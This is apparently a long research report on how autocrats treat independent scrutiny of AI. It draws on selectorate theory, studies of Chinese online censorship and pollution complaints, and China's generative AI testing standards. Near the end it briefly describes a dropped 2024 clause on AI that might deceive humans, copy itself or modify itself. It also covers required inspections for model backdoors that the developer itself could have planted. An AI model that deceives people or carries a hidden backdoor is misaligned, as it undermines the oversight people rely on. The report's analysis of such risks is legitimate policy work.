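Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used the dates on which leaders entered and left office to test whether protest makes rulers more likely to lose power. In small-coalition countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest over three years increased a leader's risk of removal by about 20 to 30%, but the result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for repression. They found no effect in large-coalition countries.

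The two estimates can be combined to gauge roughly how much press freedom endangers a ruler through protest. If one step in press freedom raises protest by a fifth of a standard deviation, and a full standard deviation raises the risk of removal by 20 to 30%, then one step raises the risk by about 4 or 5%. A leader's 10% risk of removal this year would become about 10.5%. The calculation is crude, since the two standard deviations describe slightly different quantities and protest tends to continue into later years. A free press could also endanger a ruler in other ways, for example by showing supporters that he is losing power. But protest alone seems unlikely to double the risk, as the literal reading of the 2005 figure requires.

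In the invented comparison of two AI safety programmes, a ruler preferred published scrutiny to confidential testing if scrutiny raised the risk of revolt by less than half a percentage point. The rough estimate for a whole step of press freedom is about half a point, and published AI audits would presumably add less risk. If the estimate is roughly right, many autocrats could tolerate some independent scrutiny of AI. They might still suppress it if they overestimated the danger or saw little value in what auditors might find.

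The survival tests omit press freedom but include another item on the 2005 list, human rights. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added an index of torture, extrajudicial killing, political imprisonment and disappearances, and found that it had no effect on how long leaders lasted. This counts somewhat against the claim that respecting human rights endangers a ruler. The result isn't decisive, because the test also controls for growing protest, which would hide any danger that comes through protest.

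### Which autocrats suppress freedoms

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) test the prediction that oil, aid and other free resources let threatened rulers cut coordination goods, using data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. Their index of coordination goods has four components, each of which has a weakness.

| Component | What it is meant to capture | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House civil liberties score | Personal political freedom | One score covers many different liberties |
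| Radios per 1,000 people | Access to information | The radios may receive only state broadcasts |
| Number of general strikes | Freedom of assembly | Strikes also reflect anger at the government |
| Whether data on tax revenue exist | Government transparency | A gap may reflect a weak statistics office |

They put the index's components on a common scale and averaged them, so the number of radios counts as much as civil liberties. To measure the threat of revolution, they calculated whether demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions had risen or fallen over the previous five years. They then estimated how oil, aid and coalition size affected the index five years later.

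Oil or aid worth 10% of GDP lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation where threats were growing and coalitions were smallest. It made no significant difference in large-coalition countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report similar results when they replace the whole index with the civil liberties score, so the finding doesn't depend on radios or missing tax figures.

The evidence that rulers cut these freedoms because they felt threatened is much weaker. The theory predicts that free resources make no difference when threats are declining. Yet among the smallest coalitions, each additional percentage point of GDP from oil exports lowered the index by 0.014 when threats were declining and by 0.010 when they were growing. The difference could easily be chance, but the theory predicts a larger effect under growing threats. Aid fits the theory better, with an effect of 0.012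 under growing threats and only 0.002 under declining ones, though these estimates are imprecise.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge that oil by itself has a strong effect even when threats decline, but they emphasize that oil and aid together have no significant effect in those cases. They had only 509 observations with declining threats, compared with 1,258 with growing ones, so a real effect would have been harder to detect.

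The measure of threats may partly explain this imbalance. It subtracts the average change from each country's change, so if unrest was falling slightly on average, a country where nothing had happened would count as facing a growing threat. General strikes also count in both the index and the measure of threats. A wave of strikes therefore looks like more freedom and more danger at once, and when the strikers go back to work, the index falls as if the ruler had restricted assembly. This could happen with or without oil, so it doesn't explain why oil-rich countries differ, but it makes deliberate suppression harder to identify.

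Egorov, Guriev and Sonin avoided most of these problems by studying press freedom directly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarize the tests as showing that higher oil revenue, larger known reserves and higher oil prices all reduced press freedom in non-democracies, while oil had little effect in democracies. The price result is especially useful because few rulers can move the world price of oil, so censorship is unlikely to have caused the higher price. This is better evidence than the four-part index for the claim that free resources make suppression easier.

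Rulers without free resources seem to respond to protest differently from rulers who have them. In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate how growing protest changes the size of the winning coalition over three years. In countries with the smallest coalitions and no net fuel exports, more protest led to a larger coalition, which is a step towards democracy. Fuel exports weakened this response, and the estimated coefficients imply that it reversed once net fuel exports passed roughly 6.4% of GDP.

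China imports more fuel than it exports, so these data treat it as having no oil income. The regressions therefore give little reason to expect Chinese leaders to respond to protest by tightening control. If they suppress independent scrutiny of AI, it is probably for some reason other than oil or aid, such as being able to censor without much economic harm.

### The dispute over coalition size

Much of the statistical case for selectorate theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. They measured coalition size, W, by giving a country one point for each of four conditions: a civilian regime, a chief executive who did not inherit power or win a rigged election without opponents, open recruitment to that office, and competitive parties. W mostly measures democracy (its correlation with standard democracy scores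 is about 0.8), so to show that coalition size matters in its own right, they had to separate its effect from those of democracy's other features.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that their method did not do this. Suppose that an outcome y, such as political rights, depends on coalition size W and democracy D:

y = β₀ + β₁W + β₂D + ε

β₁ and β₂ are the effects of coalition size and democracy, and ε is everything else. The book's authors first used coalition size to predict democracy:

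D = γ₀ + γ₁W + ν

Here ν is the part of democracy that coalition size does not predict. They then put ν into the first equation in place of D. Substituting the second equation into the first shows the consequence:

y = (β₀ + β₂γ₀) + (β₁ + β₂γ₁)W + β₂ν + ε

The coefficient on W now includes part of democracy's effect. Suppose coalition size has no effect on political rights, full democracy raises them by 6 points, and W and D rise together one for one. Then β₁ is 0, β₂ is 6 and γ₁ is 1, and the method gives an estimated effect of 6 points for coalition size, all of which is due to democracy. Leaving democracy out of the regression would produce the same error.

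When Clarke and Stone put the original variables back, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The longer version, *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006), includes estimates for both kinds of public good. The table shows the effect of moving from the smallest coalition to the largest.

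| Outcome | Kind of good | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights, on a seven-point scale | Coordination good | +5.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Life expectancy | Standard public good | +13.5 years | +2.7 years |
| Adult illiteracy | Standard public good | −36 percentage points | −13 percentage points |

All three corrected effects remain statistically significant, but the effect on civil liberties does not, and the effect on whether countries report tax data falls by more than half. Most of the health and education results hold, though the effects are generally smaller. Coalition size therefore predicts health and education better than it predicts civil liberties, which weakens the case for using it to predict censorship.

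In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that coalition size fails to predict public and private goods. Their new tests control directly for the other elements of democracy.

The two sides disagree about whether coalition size explains anything that democracy does not. This is hard to establish for coordination goods because freedoms are close to what people mean by democracy. A country gets a point towards W, the measure of coalition size, for having competitive parties, and parties can hardly compete without some freedom to speak and organize. Controlling for democracy may therefore leave little variation in civil liberties for coalition size to explain.

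Clarke and Stone do not dispute that autocracies have fewer freedoms. They attribute the failure of the book's central results to the close correlation between the outcomes and democracy. Their criticism therefore does not undermine the broad expectation that autocrats will restrict independent scrutiny of AI. The evidence is much weaker for the more specific prediction that an autocrat with a broad coalition will allow more scrutiny than one with a narrow coalition.

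This dispute matters less for the findings on oil. In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith ran their tests once with W and once with a standard democracy score, and found with both measures that oil reduced coordination goods in the least democratic countries.

Clarke and Stone also tried an alternative measure, the share of the electorate that had voted for the governing parties. Of 29 usable tests, 2 supported selectorate theory, 10 contradicted it and 17 gave no significant result. The data come from 20 democracies, so they are a poor guide to how autocrats behave.

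After the dispute, the least secure claim is that coordination goods threaten a ruler more than standard public goods do. The 2003 book measured both kinds, but the tests in question examine what governments provide, not whether providing it makes leaders more likely to lose office. The later work on protest and oil measures only coordination goods. The study that Bueno de Mesquita and Downs summarized in 2005 is still the main statistical support for the claim that newspapers shorten an autocrat's time in power and clinics do not.

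### Later tests

*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) returned to the question with better data from as many as 164 countries. Its new measure of coalition size uses data from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country's politics. The measure combines the independence of the election authority, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers parties face, and whether power passes through a family, the military or a single party. The first three are close to the political rights on the 2005 list of coordination goods, so a change in the measure partly reflects whether a ruler is making it easier to organize.

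They first estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from factors such as past protest, economic growth, existing institutions and the leader's health. They then examined how institutions changed over the next few years. Leaders tended to loosen control when the estimated risk of a revolution by the public was higher, and to tighten it when the estimated risk of a coup by their own elites was higher. In their simpler model, a 10-percentage-point rise in the risk of revolution went with an increase of about 0.014 in coalition size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same rise in coup risk went with a decrease of about 0.037.

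So an autocrat who fears protests about AI will not necessarily silence its critics, and might offer concessions instead. Suppression could be more likely when the ruler fears that insiders will use AI to replace him, even if the public is quiet. However, these inferences rest on averages across very different countries. The 2022 tests do not include oil or aid, so they can't show whether rulers with such free resources behave differently. They also do not measure press freedom separately.

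The estimated risks are also rough. The first-stage models explain less than a tenth of the variation in revolutions and coups, leaving aside permanent differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because a leader who sees a revolt coming will try to prevent it. The argument is reasonable, but it means a failure to predict revolts cannot count against the theory.

Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods and fewer freedoms the longer they stay in power, while private goods become a larger share of the rewards they hand out. Because public goods decline too, the finding is weak evidence that rulers single out coordination goods.

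Leaders seem to allow fewer freedoms as their position becomes safer, which complicates the idea that rulers suppress freedoms mainly because they are in danger. In *Leader Survival*, a small-coalition leader's risk of removal after five years is less than a sixth of what it was after one month. Suppression may help make leaders safer, or they may restrict freedoms because they no longer need to please anyone. Either way, how long a ruler has held office may help predict how he will treat AI critics.

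### From press freedom to scrutiny of AI

None of these studies measures scrutiny of a technology. Press freedom is the closest substitute, but a single national rating can't show whether a government bans all criticism of AI or grants the limited permission Lorentzen describes. That difference could matter more than the overall rating.

The data also omit most of what a ruler might gain from scrutiny. They record whether leaders lost office, and none of those leaders did so because of an AI accident. Even a perfect estimate of the political danger from a free press would therefore not show whether protection against catastrophic AI risk was worth that danger.

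A better dataset would record whether outsiders in each country may test an AI model without permission, whether they may publish what they find, and what happened to those who did. But few autocracies develop advanced AI models, so even with this data, a comparison between countries would have very few cases. Researchers can find many more within one country, where officials decide every day which complaints to leave alone and which to remove.

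## What Chinese authorities censor and what criticism they permit

People in China post complaints about officials, prices, schools and factories every day, and censors at websites and in government remove some of them. If the authorities see public debate as a coordination good, censors should delete whatever helps people organize and leave much ordinary criticism alone. Researchers found roughly this pattern in 2011 and 2013. Critics think the researchers overstated how safe it was to criticize the state, and the authorities seem to have become stricter since.

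### How to study deleted posts

Censors don't explain their decisions, so researchers have to work them out indirectly. Each method misses something.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download posts quickly, then return to see which have gone | Which published posts censors delete | Posts that sites blocked before publication, and posts people were afraid to write |
| Submit posts written for the purpose | Whether changing the content changes the outcome, including blocking before publication | Topics the researchers didn't try, and punishment of real authors |
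| Set up a website | The tools and advice available to site owners | What officials privately tell the large platforms |
| Collect leaked instructions | What propaganda officials tell editors to do | Instructions that nobody leaked, and whether editors obeyed |

In their 2013 study, King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Their main sample covered the first half of 2011 and contained about 3.7 million posts. They had to collect posts quickly because censors made most of their deletions within 24 hours. Deletions were easy to recognize because sites left notices in their place.

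*China's Media Censorship* (Tai 2014) analyzes 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and finds that, over the years, officials banned fewer news reports and guided more of them. Counts of deleted posts would miss this guidance, because a report that editors have already adjusted doesn't need deleting.

### Crowds and criticism

King and colleagues found that censors deleted about 13% of all posts. The researchers had sorted topics beforehand by how politically sensitive they seemed, but this ranking predicted deletion poorly. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics, 17% on the middle group and 16% on the least sensitive.

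Events had more effect on deletion. The researchers found 87 surges in posts on a topic, traced each to a real event, and compared deletion during the surge with deletion on the same topic at other times. They classed an event as having collective action potential if it involved a protest or crowd outside the internet, concerned someone who had organized such action before, or stirred nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest. For these events, the share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 points for other news.

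They then estimated deletion rates separately for posts that supported the state and posts that criticized it. Censors deleted about 80% of each kind when the posts were about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, or bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. They deleted about 10% of each kind when the posts were about the one-child policy, corruption policy, or rising food prices. Censors left up a post that accused the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, of greed and immorality, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to compensate people for demolished homes.

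Three of the heavily censored cases are especially useful for thinking about AI:

- In Jiangsu province, people wrote that battery factories had given their children lead poisoning and that hospitals would not release the test results. Villagers had gathered at the factory to demand answers. Their target was a company, but this did not protect their posts.
- Chen Fei, an environmental activist, had the central government's support. He had also founded an organization with more than 400 members. Censors deleted every post on a local website that supported his lottery to raise money for environmental protection.
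- After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodized salt protected against radiation caused a rush on shops in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but censors deleted posts about it heavily. King and colleagues think this was because someone other than the government was moving crowds, though officials could also have wanted to stop panic buying.

Censors also removed pornography and criticism of censorship at a high rate, whether or not there was a surge. The explanation based on crowds fits criticism of censorship less well. Censors may remove it to protect themselves.

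### Posts written for an experiment

The 2011 data could not include posts that websites stopped before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 social media sites between April and July 2013. They chose at random which events each account would write about and whether each post would support or criticize the government.

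Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticizing the government instead of supporting it had an estimated effect close to zero on each of 12 topics, and only one of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The experiment provides stronger evidence about criticism than about collective action. Supportive and critical posts concerned the same events, so they differed in little besides their stance on the government. But the researchers could not randomize the events. Their four collective action events were a self-immolation over Tibet, a deadly clash in Xinjiang, a village land protest, and an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment. Censors might have been strict about Tibet, Xinjiang and Ai for reasons unrelated to collective action.

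King and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at surges of posts that covered the same subjects but didn't involve protest. Censors deleted only 12% of posts in a surge about Tibet, 10% in one about Xinjiang and 6% in one that mentioned Ai. But the posts were about a woman's choice of husband, a government office with a 54-character name, and artists' cats. These topics are too harmless to show how censors would treat a serious essay on Tibet.

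Two borderline cases suggest that people could share their anger in public if no crowd was likely to form on a mainland street. In the first, a women's rights advocate protested against a school principal who had taken six girls to a hotel, and people across China posted photographs of themselves holding copies of her sign. Censors did not treat this online campaign more harshly than ordinary news. The second case was the annual democracy march in Hong Kong, and censors did not single out posts about it either.

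To learn how websites censor, the researchers also set up their own site. They rented a server, installed popular Chinese forum software, and asked the supplier's support staff how to comply with the government's requirements. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The software included many ways to hold and delete posts. People involved in censorship said they were often unsure exactly what the government required.

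In the experiment, 66 of the 100 sites used automated review on at least some posts. Sites held back 40% of all submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of what the researchers wrote was lost to automated review. The filter was crude and often caught praise for the government's fight against corruption, apparently because such posts contained the word "corruption". It was mostly human censors who singled out posts about collective action.

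Government-run sites held back more posts than private ones. King and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose his job, while private site owners want to attract users. The same caution could affect criticism of AI, so if a Chinese website removes an article about a faulty AI system, the decision may have been made by a nervous employee rather than by officials in Beijing.

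### Was the criticism invited?

The Chinese government regularly asks the public to comment on draft policies. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* that many of the posts in King and colleagues' 2013 study coincided with such consultations. That study counted invited and uninvited criticism together, so its results might show only that censors spare people who answer an official request.

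The overall deletion rate could be low even if censors delete much of the uninvited criticism. If, for illustration, nine out of ten critical posts were invited, and censors deleted 5% of those and 40% of the rest, the overall rate would be 8.5%, close to the 10% in the 2013 study. After reanalysing the study's aggregate data and examining censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky call for a more conservative version of the original claim. Their objection concerns how much criticism is safe and does little to weaken the finding that censors target collective action.

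The 2014 experiment had already provided evidence against part of this objection. Some of its topics, such as fines for driving through yellow lights, were policies on which officials might have wanted opinions. Others were a stock market crash, an investigation of a vice-governor of Sichuan, and a criminal case against the son of a well-known army performer. The government is unlikely to have wanted public comment on these, yet critical posts about them fared about as well as supportive ones.

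Consultations may also help critics organize. Teets (2024), in *Listening and Learning*, argues that comment periods under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, give advocates a legitimate way to reach policymakers and something to mobilize around. So an engineer might safely warn about a dangerous kind of AI model while a draft rule is open for comment, but take a greater risk by publishing the same warning a few months later.

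The target of criticism could also matter. *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) argues that censors consider whether a piece could turn into an attack on one-party rule, and so treat challenges to the party's leading role differently from criticism of the government's performance. This partly conflicts with the 2014 study, whose researchers found many uncensored posts calling for multi-party competition. Perhaps censors are stricter with newspapers than with ordinary people's blogs.

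The evidence on criticism of Xi himself is also mixed. In December 2013 he bought lunch at a Beijing steamed-bun shop, and King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts about the visit. Censors deleted 18% of the posts that criticized him and 14% of those that supported him, a difference that could be due to chance. But Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* reports that censors removed many online reactions in 2018, when the party proposed abolishing the president's term limits. According to Freedom House's *Retooling censorship, Xinjiang cotton, Hong Kong press freedom* (2021), they also removed an essay by the former premier Wen Jiabao, probably because it implicitly criticized Xi.

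In selectorate theory, a leader has to fear rivals inside the regime as well as protesters. Wen's essay was not drawing a crowd, but powerful people could learn from a former premier's criticism that others among them are unhappy. A signed warning about AI from a retired general could therefore worry the leadership more than thousands of angry comments about a chatbot.

### Public complaints about polluters

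Censorship studies show what officials remove, but not whether the criticism they leave up achieves anything. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using complaints about factories.

China automatically collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 major plants, which produce more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators and the public can see the data in real time, yet more than a third of the plants' owners broke pollution standards in 2019. Local regulators therefore knew about many violations they had failed to stop.

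In an eight-month experiment, the researchers randomly assigned plants to a control group or to groups that would receive different kinds of complaint. When a plant in a complaint group exceeded its limit, citizen volunteers complained either privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter. The volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations.

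Compared with the control group, private complaints reduced plants' later violations by about 25%, while public complaints with nearly the same wording reduced them by more than 60%. Public complaints also lowered sulphur dioxide concentrations in emissions by 12.2% and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%.

Regulators learned nothing new about emissions from the complaints, only that someone was unhappy. To test whether public attention mattered, Buntaine and colleagues added ten likes and shares to some Weibo posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the site. The researchers conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution.

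The fear of unrest that leads censors to delete posts can also make local officials do their jobs. This complicates the earlier comparison between confidential testing and published scrutiny of AI, which assumed that officials would act on what they learned. Violations continued even though regulators could see accurate emissions data. A provincial office warned by a state AI laboratory about a dangerous product might likewise do nothing until somebody complains in public.

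However, the experiment took place under favourable conditions. The central government had declared a "war on pollution", set the limits, published the data and told local environmental agencies to open social media accounts. Its environmental complaints service received almost 1.9 million complaints between 2017 and 2019. Citizens who complained were asking local officials to enforce Beijing's own rules. They also didn't need to discover anything, whereas an AI auditor often has to find a fault that nobody has measured.

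### Air monitors that bypass local officials

The central government can also check on local officials without help from citizens. City governments used to control the air-quality figures they sent to Beijing. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), automatic monitors introduced in 2014 revealed how much cities had been under-reporting pollution.

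Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured the under-reporting by comparing figures from just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. Automating the monitors would not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the figures would suggest that the earlier ones were too low. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. A city whose reported level rose from 100 units to 135 had been hiding about a quarter of its pollution.

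In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected.

Automatic monitoring gave the public more accurate information, but it did not create a group of outsiders who could decide what to investigate next. This makes it attractive to a ruler who wants honest reports without independent scrutiny. Beijing could similarly run automatic tests on companies' AI models and collect the results directly, so that provincial officials with a stake in a local company could not alter them.

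Such tests would work best for dangers that officials had already identified. A PM10 monitor measures PM10 reliably, but it would not detect an unfamiliar poison. Similarly, an automatic test for known cyberattack methods could miss a model that had learned a new one. Outside researchers are most useful for finding these problems, and the air-monitoring results don't show that a central government can do without them.

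### Signs of tighter control

The main deletion data come from 2011 and 2013, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese people can say now. More recent sources describe tighter control, but none repeats the earlier measurements.

Li's *China plans to review every single social media comment* describes a draft regulation that would make platforms review all user comments before publication and hold people responsible for comments others leave under their posts. Many sites studied in 2013 published first and deleted later. If platforms reviewed everything beforehand, researchers who count deleted posts would see less censorship even as it increased.

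Companies may also have become harder to criticize. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) reports that the authorities have restricted economic journalism, which used to be freer, and have arrested people for reporting bad economic news. Large private companies and state-owned enterprises press the state to censor negative reports about them. An AI company that officials consider important to the economy could presumably do the same.

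Local authorities can obstruct even state media journalists. *Freedom of Expression* (2024), by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes how local security personnel manhandled reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV and China Media Group at the site of a fatal gas explosion in Hebei province in March 2024. People criticized this online, and the party-affiliated journalists' association issued a rare statement in support of the press. The incident looks more like local officials hiding bad news than central censorship, but local officials could hide an AI accident in the same way.

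By 2026, legal risks were a serious concern. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026), which guides British officials deciding asylum claims from opponents and critics of the Chinese state, advises that even a refused claim is unlikely to be "clearly unfounded". The Jamestown Foundation's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* describes a draft law that would let the authorities freeze assets linked to "fake information". If officials applied such a law to a disputed AI safety report, its authors could lose access to their assets as well as the web page.

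### What critics of AI might expect

The pollution experiment suggests that Chinese authorities could tolerate, and even act on, a complaint that a company's AI product breaks a central rule. They might also tolerate a complaint about a city's faulty welfare software, if local officials didn't suppress it first. Tolerating either complaint would fit Lorentzen's account of rulers who use criticism to supervise their subordinates.

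The same complaint would probably become much riskier if the victims met outside the company's office. The lead-poisoning case suggests that censors would then delete posts about the fault as well as the meeting, since they removed material on whole events rather than only calls to protest. Technical information about a dangerous model could disappear when most people wanted it.

Research on AI content control could be hard to publish in China even if no reader thought of protesting. A study that lists the political questions a chatbot refuses to answer is close to criticism of the censors, which the censors deleted at all times.

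Warnings about catastrophic AI risk are harder to classify. A technical paper on how to test whether models help people make biological weapons gives readers little reason to gather, so censors might ignore it. But a widely shared warning that a particular model could cause an epidemic might send people rushing to pharmacies. The salt rumour suggests that censors would remove such a warning even if it didn't criticize the government. They might also remove it even if it were true, because they would have only about a day to decide.

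Chen Fei's case suggests that an AI safety group with hundreds of members could attract censorship even if the government approved of its cause. An individual expert who advised a ministry would be less likely to be censored. This would favour safety work by people the state already employs or consults, and leave few outsiders able to continue it if the state lost interest.

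## What China's AI rules require and who receives the information

Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, Chinese regulators expect it to filter its training data, test the model on thousands of questions and give the authorities a report. Most of the risks on the official list are ordinary ones, such as discrimination and leaked personal information. Only a few are clearly political, though companies should test for those more thoroughly than for most others. The list doesn't explicitly include any catastrophic AI risks. Members of the public learn what a service is for and how to complain about it, but the standards don't require anyone to tell them the test results.

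The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears throughout these rules, means both "safety" and "security". The main standard's own English title uses "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety", because the standard deals more with accidents than with sabotage. A rule about *anquan* can cover a wrong medical answer, a hacked server and a call to overthrow the government.

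### Which rules bind companies

The basic regulations are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven state bodies issued them in July 2023, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the measures govern AI services directly and that technical documents supply the practical detail.

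Two of those documents matter most. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The second, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard that builds on the first and is better known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

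The 2025 standard is only recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, lists four standards on generative AI that took effect that year and classes only the one on labelling AI content as mandatory. But companies may find the 2025 standard hard to ignore if regulators use it when they process filings, which companies make to register a model or algorithm with an authority. Its drafters say they meant it to support this work.

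Under the 2024 document, a company that files should submit a safety assessment report, and a company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model must choose one that is on file with the authorities. A developer that failed to file could therefore lose business customers as well as its own users.

Neither document sets a penalty, so any penalty would have to come from the regulations behind them. CSET's editors think it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

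### How a company tests its chatbot

Suppose a company is preparing a chatbot under the 2025 standard. Before it collects text from a website, it takes a random sample, and rejects the site if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples the text again after collecting it and filters whatever it keeps. It then prepares four lists:

- at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week;
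- at least 2,000 questions that might provoke risky answers, covering all 31 risks on the official list;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer.

The company uses samples from these lists, and from its training data, to run the following tests.

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
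| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

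Most of these figures come from an appendix provided "for reference", but the 90% mark also appears in the main requirements. The 2024 document has the same pass marks.

The last test prevents a company from making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions a general chatbot should answer cover at least 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs". If a list of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on each subject, a sample of 300 would include about 12 on the political system. A model that refused all 12 would refuse 4% of the sample and could still pass. If it also refused every question about history, it would refuse 8% and fail. Developers therefore need a model that gives acceptable answers on most of these subjects.

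Under the 2024 document, the company could test the model in-house or hire an outside agency. If it tested in-house, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part all had to sign the report. For every requirement it failed, the company had to explain why and either prove that it had achieved the same effect another way or describe how it would comply later. The 2025 standard has no section on signatures or reports, but companies should still repeat their in-house assessment after an important update.

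An outside agency working for the company may be more honest than the company's own staff, but its review is not independent, because the company chooses the agency and the official list determines what the agency looks for.

### What the 31 risks cover

The standard divides the 31 risks into five groups. The table sorts the risks by the kind of harm involved, which required judgement in several cases.

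| Group, in the official order | Risks | Clearly political | Political or ordinary, depending on use | Ordinary harm | Explicitly catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
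| **Total** | **31** | **3** | **4** | **24** | **0** |

The three clearly political risks are inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. Four others could be political in some cases but not others: promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, spreading "false and harmful information", and any other content that the law prohibits. A filter for false information, for example, might block a fake cancer cure or a true report that officials deny. Between 10% and 23% of the listed risks are political, depending on how many of these four are counted.

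The other 24 are ordinary harms, such as discrimination against women or older people, theft of trade secrets, defamation, and the unauthorized use of someone's face. Few protections against these harms would help anyone organize against the government, so the protections look like standard public goods.

No item mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could interpret "endangering national security" or harm to another person's health broadly enough to cover instructions for making a pathogen, but a company could prepare all 2,000 questions without asking about pathogens.

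The political risks get more attention than their number suggests. Companies should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other 14 risks. They should write at least 50 test questions for each risk in these two groups but only 20 for each of the rest, and the questions that the model should refuse need to cover only these two groups. A single item can also be very broad. "Undermining social stability" could include an essay on separatism, a call to strike, or villagers discussing where to meet about a polluting factory.

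The order of the list is weaker evidence of the drafters' priorities. TC260 took its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from earlier rules on online content, and Conventus Law notes that the prohibitions in a 2023 draft generally matched those rules. The political items may come first partly because the drafters started from a list made for websites.

According to its introduction, the 2025 standard is intended mainly for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". These traits are close to those that define a coordination good, and the focus on them fits the evidence that Chinese censors care most about collective action. A government worried mainly about engineered diseases or automated hacking would more likely have selected services by what their models can do. However, companies whose services fall under the standard must deal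 with copyright and medical errors as well as politics.

### The missing clause on weapons

The 2024 document had a clause on severe risks that the 2025 standard lacks. In that clause, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term dangers, be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

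The clause had little practical force even in 2024. It was in chapter 4, but the assessment companies had to report on covered only chapters 5 to 8. No company had to show what it had done about biological weapons, and none of the required test questions concerned these weapons.

The drafters may have removed it because they cared less about these dangers by 2025, or because they wanted a narrower standard for commercial products and left long-term dangers to other documents. The second explanation would also explain why they removed a duty to assess whether supplies of chips and software were secure, and several requirements that serve political control, including a ban on training with information that the authorities have blocked and a duty to guide the model towards "positive" content in every conversation.

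The standard now also includes some technical protections. Companies should regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This is the closest the standard comes to checking for hidden loyalties, but the developer does the checking and could have put the backdoor there itself.

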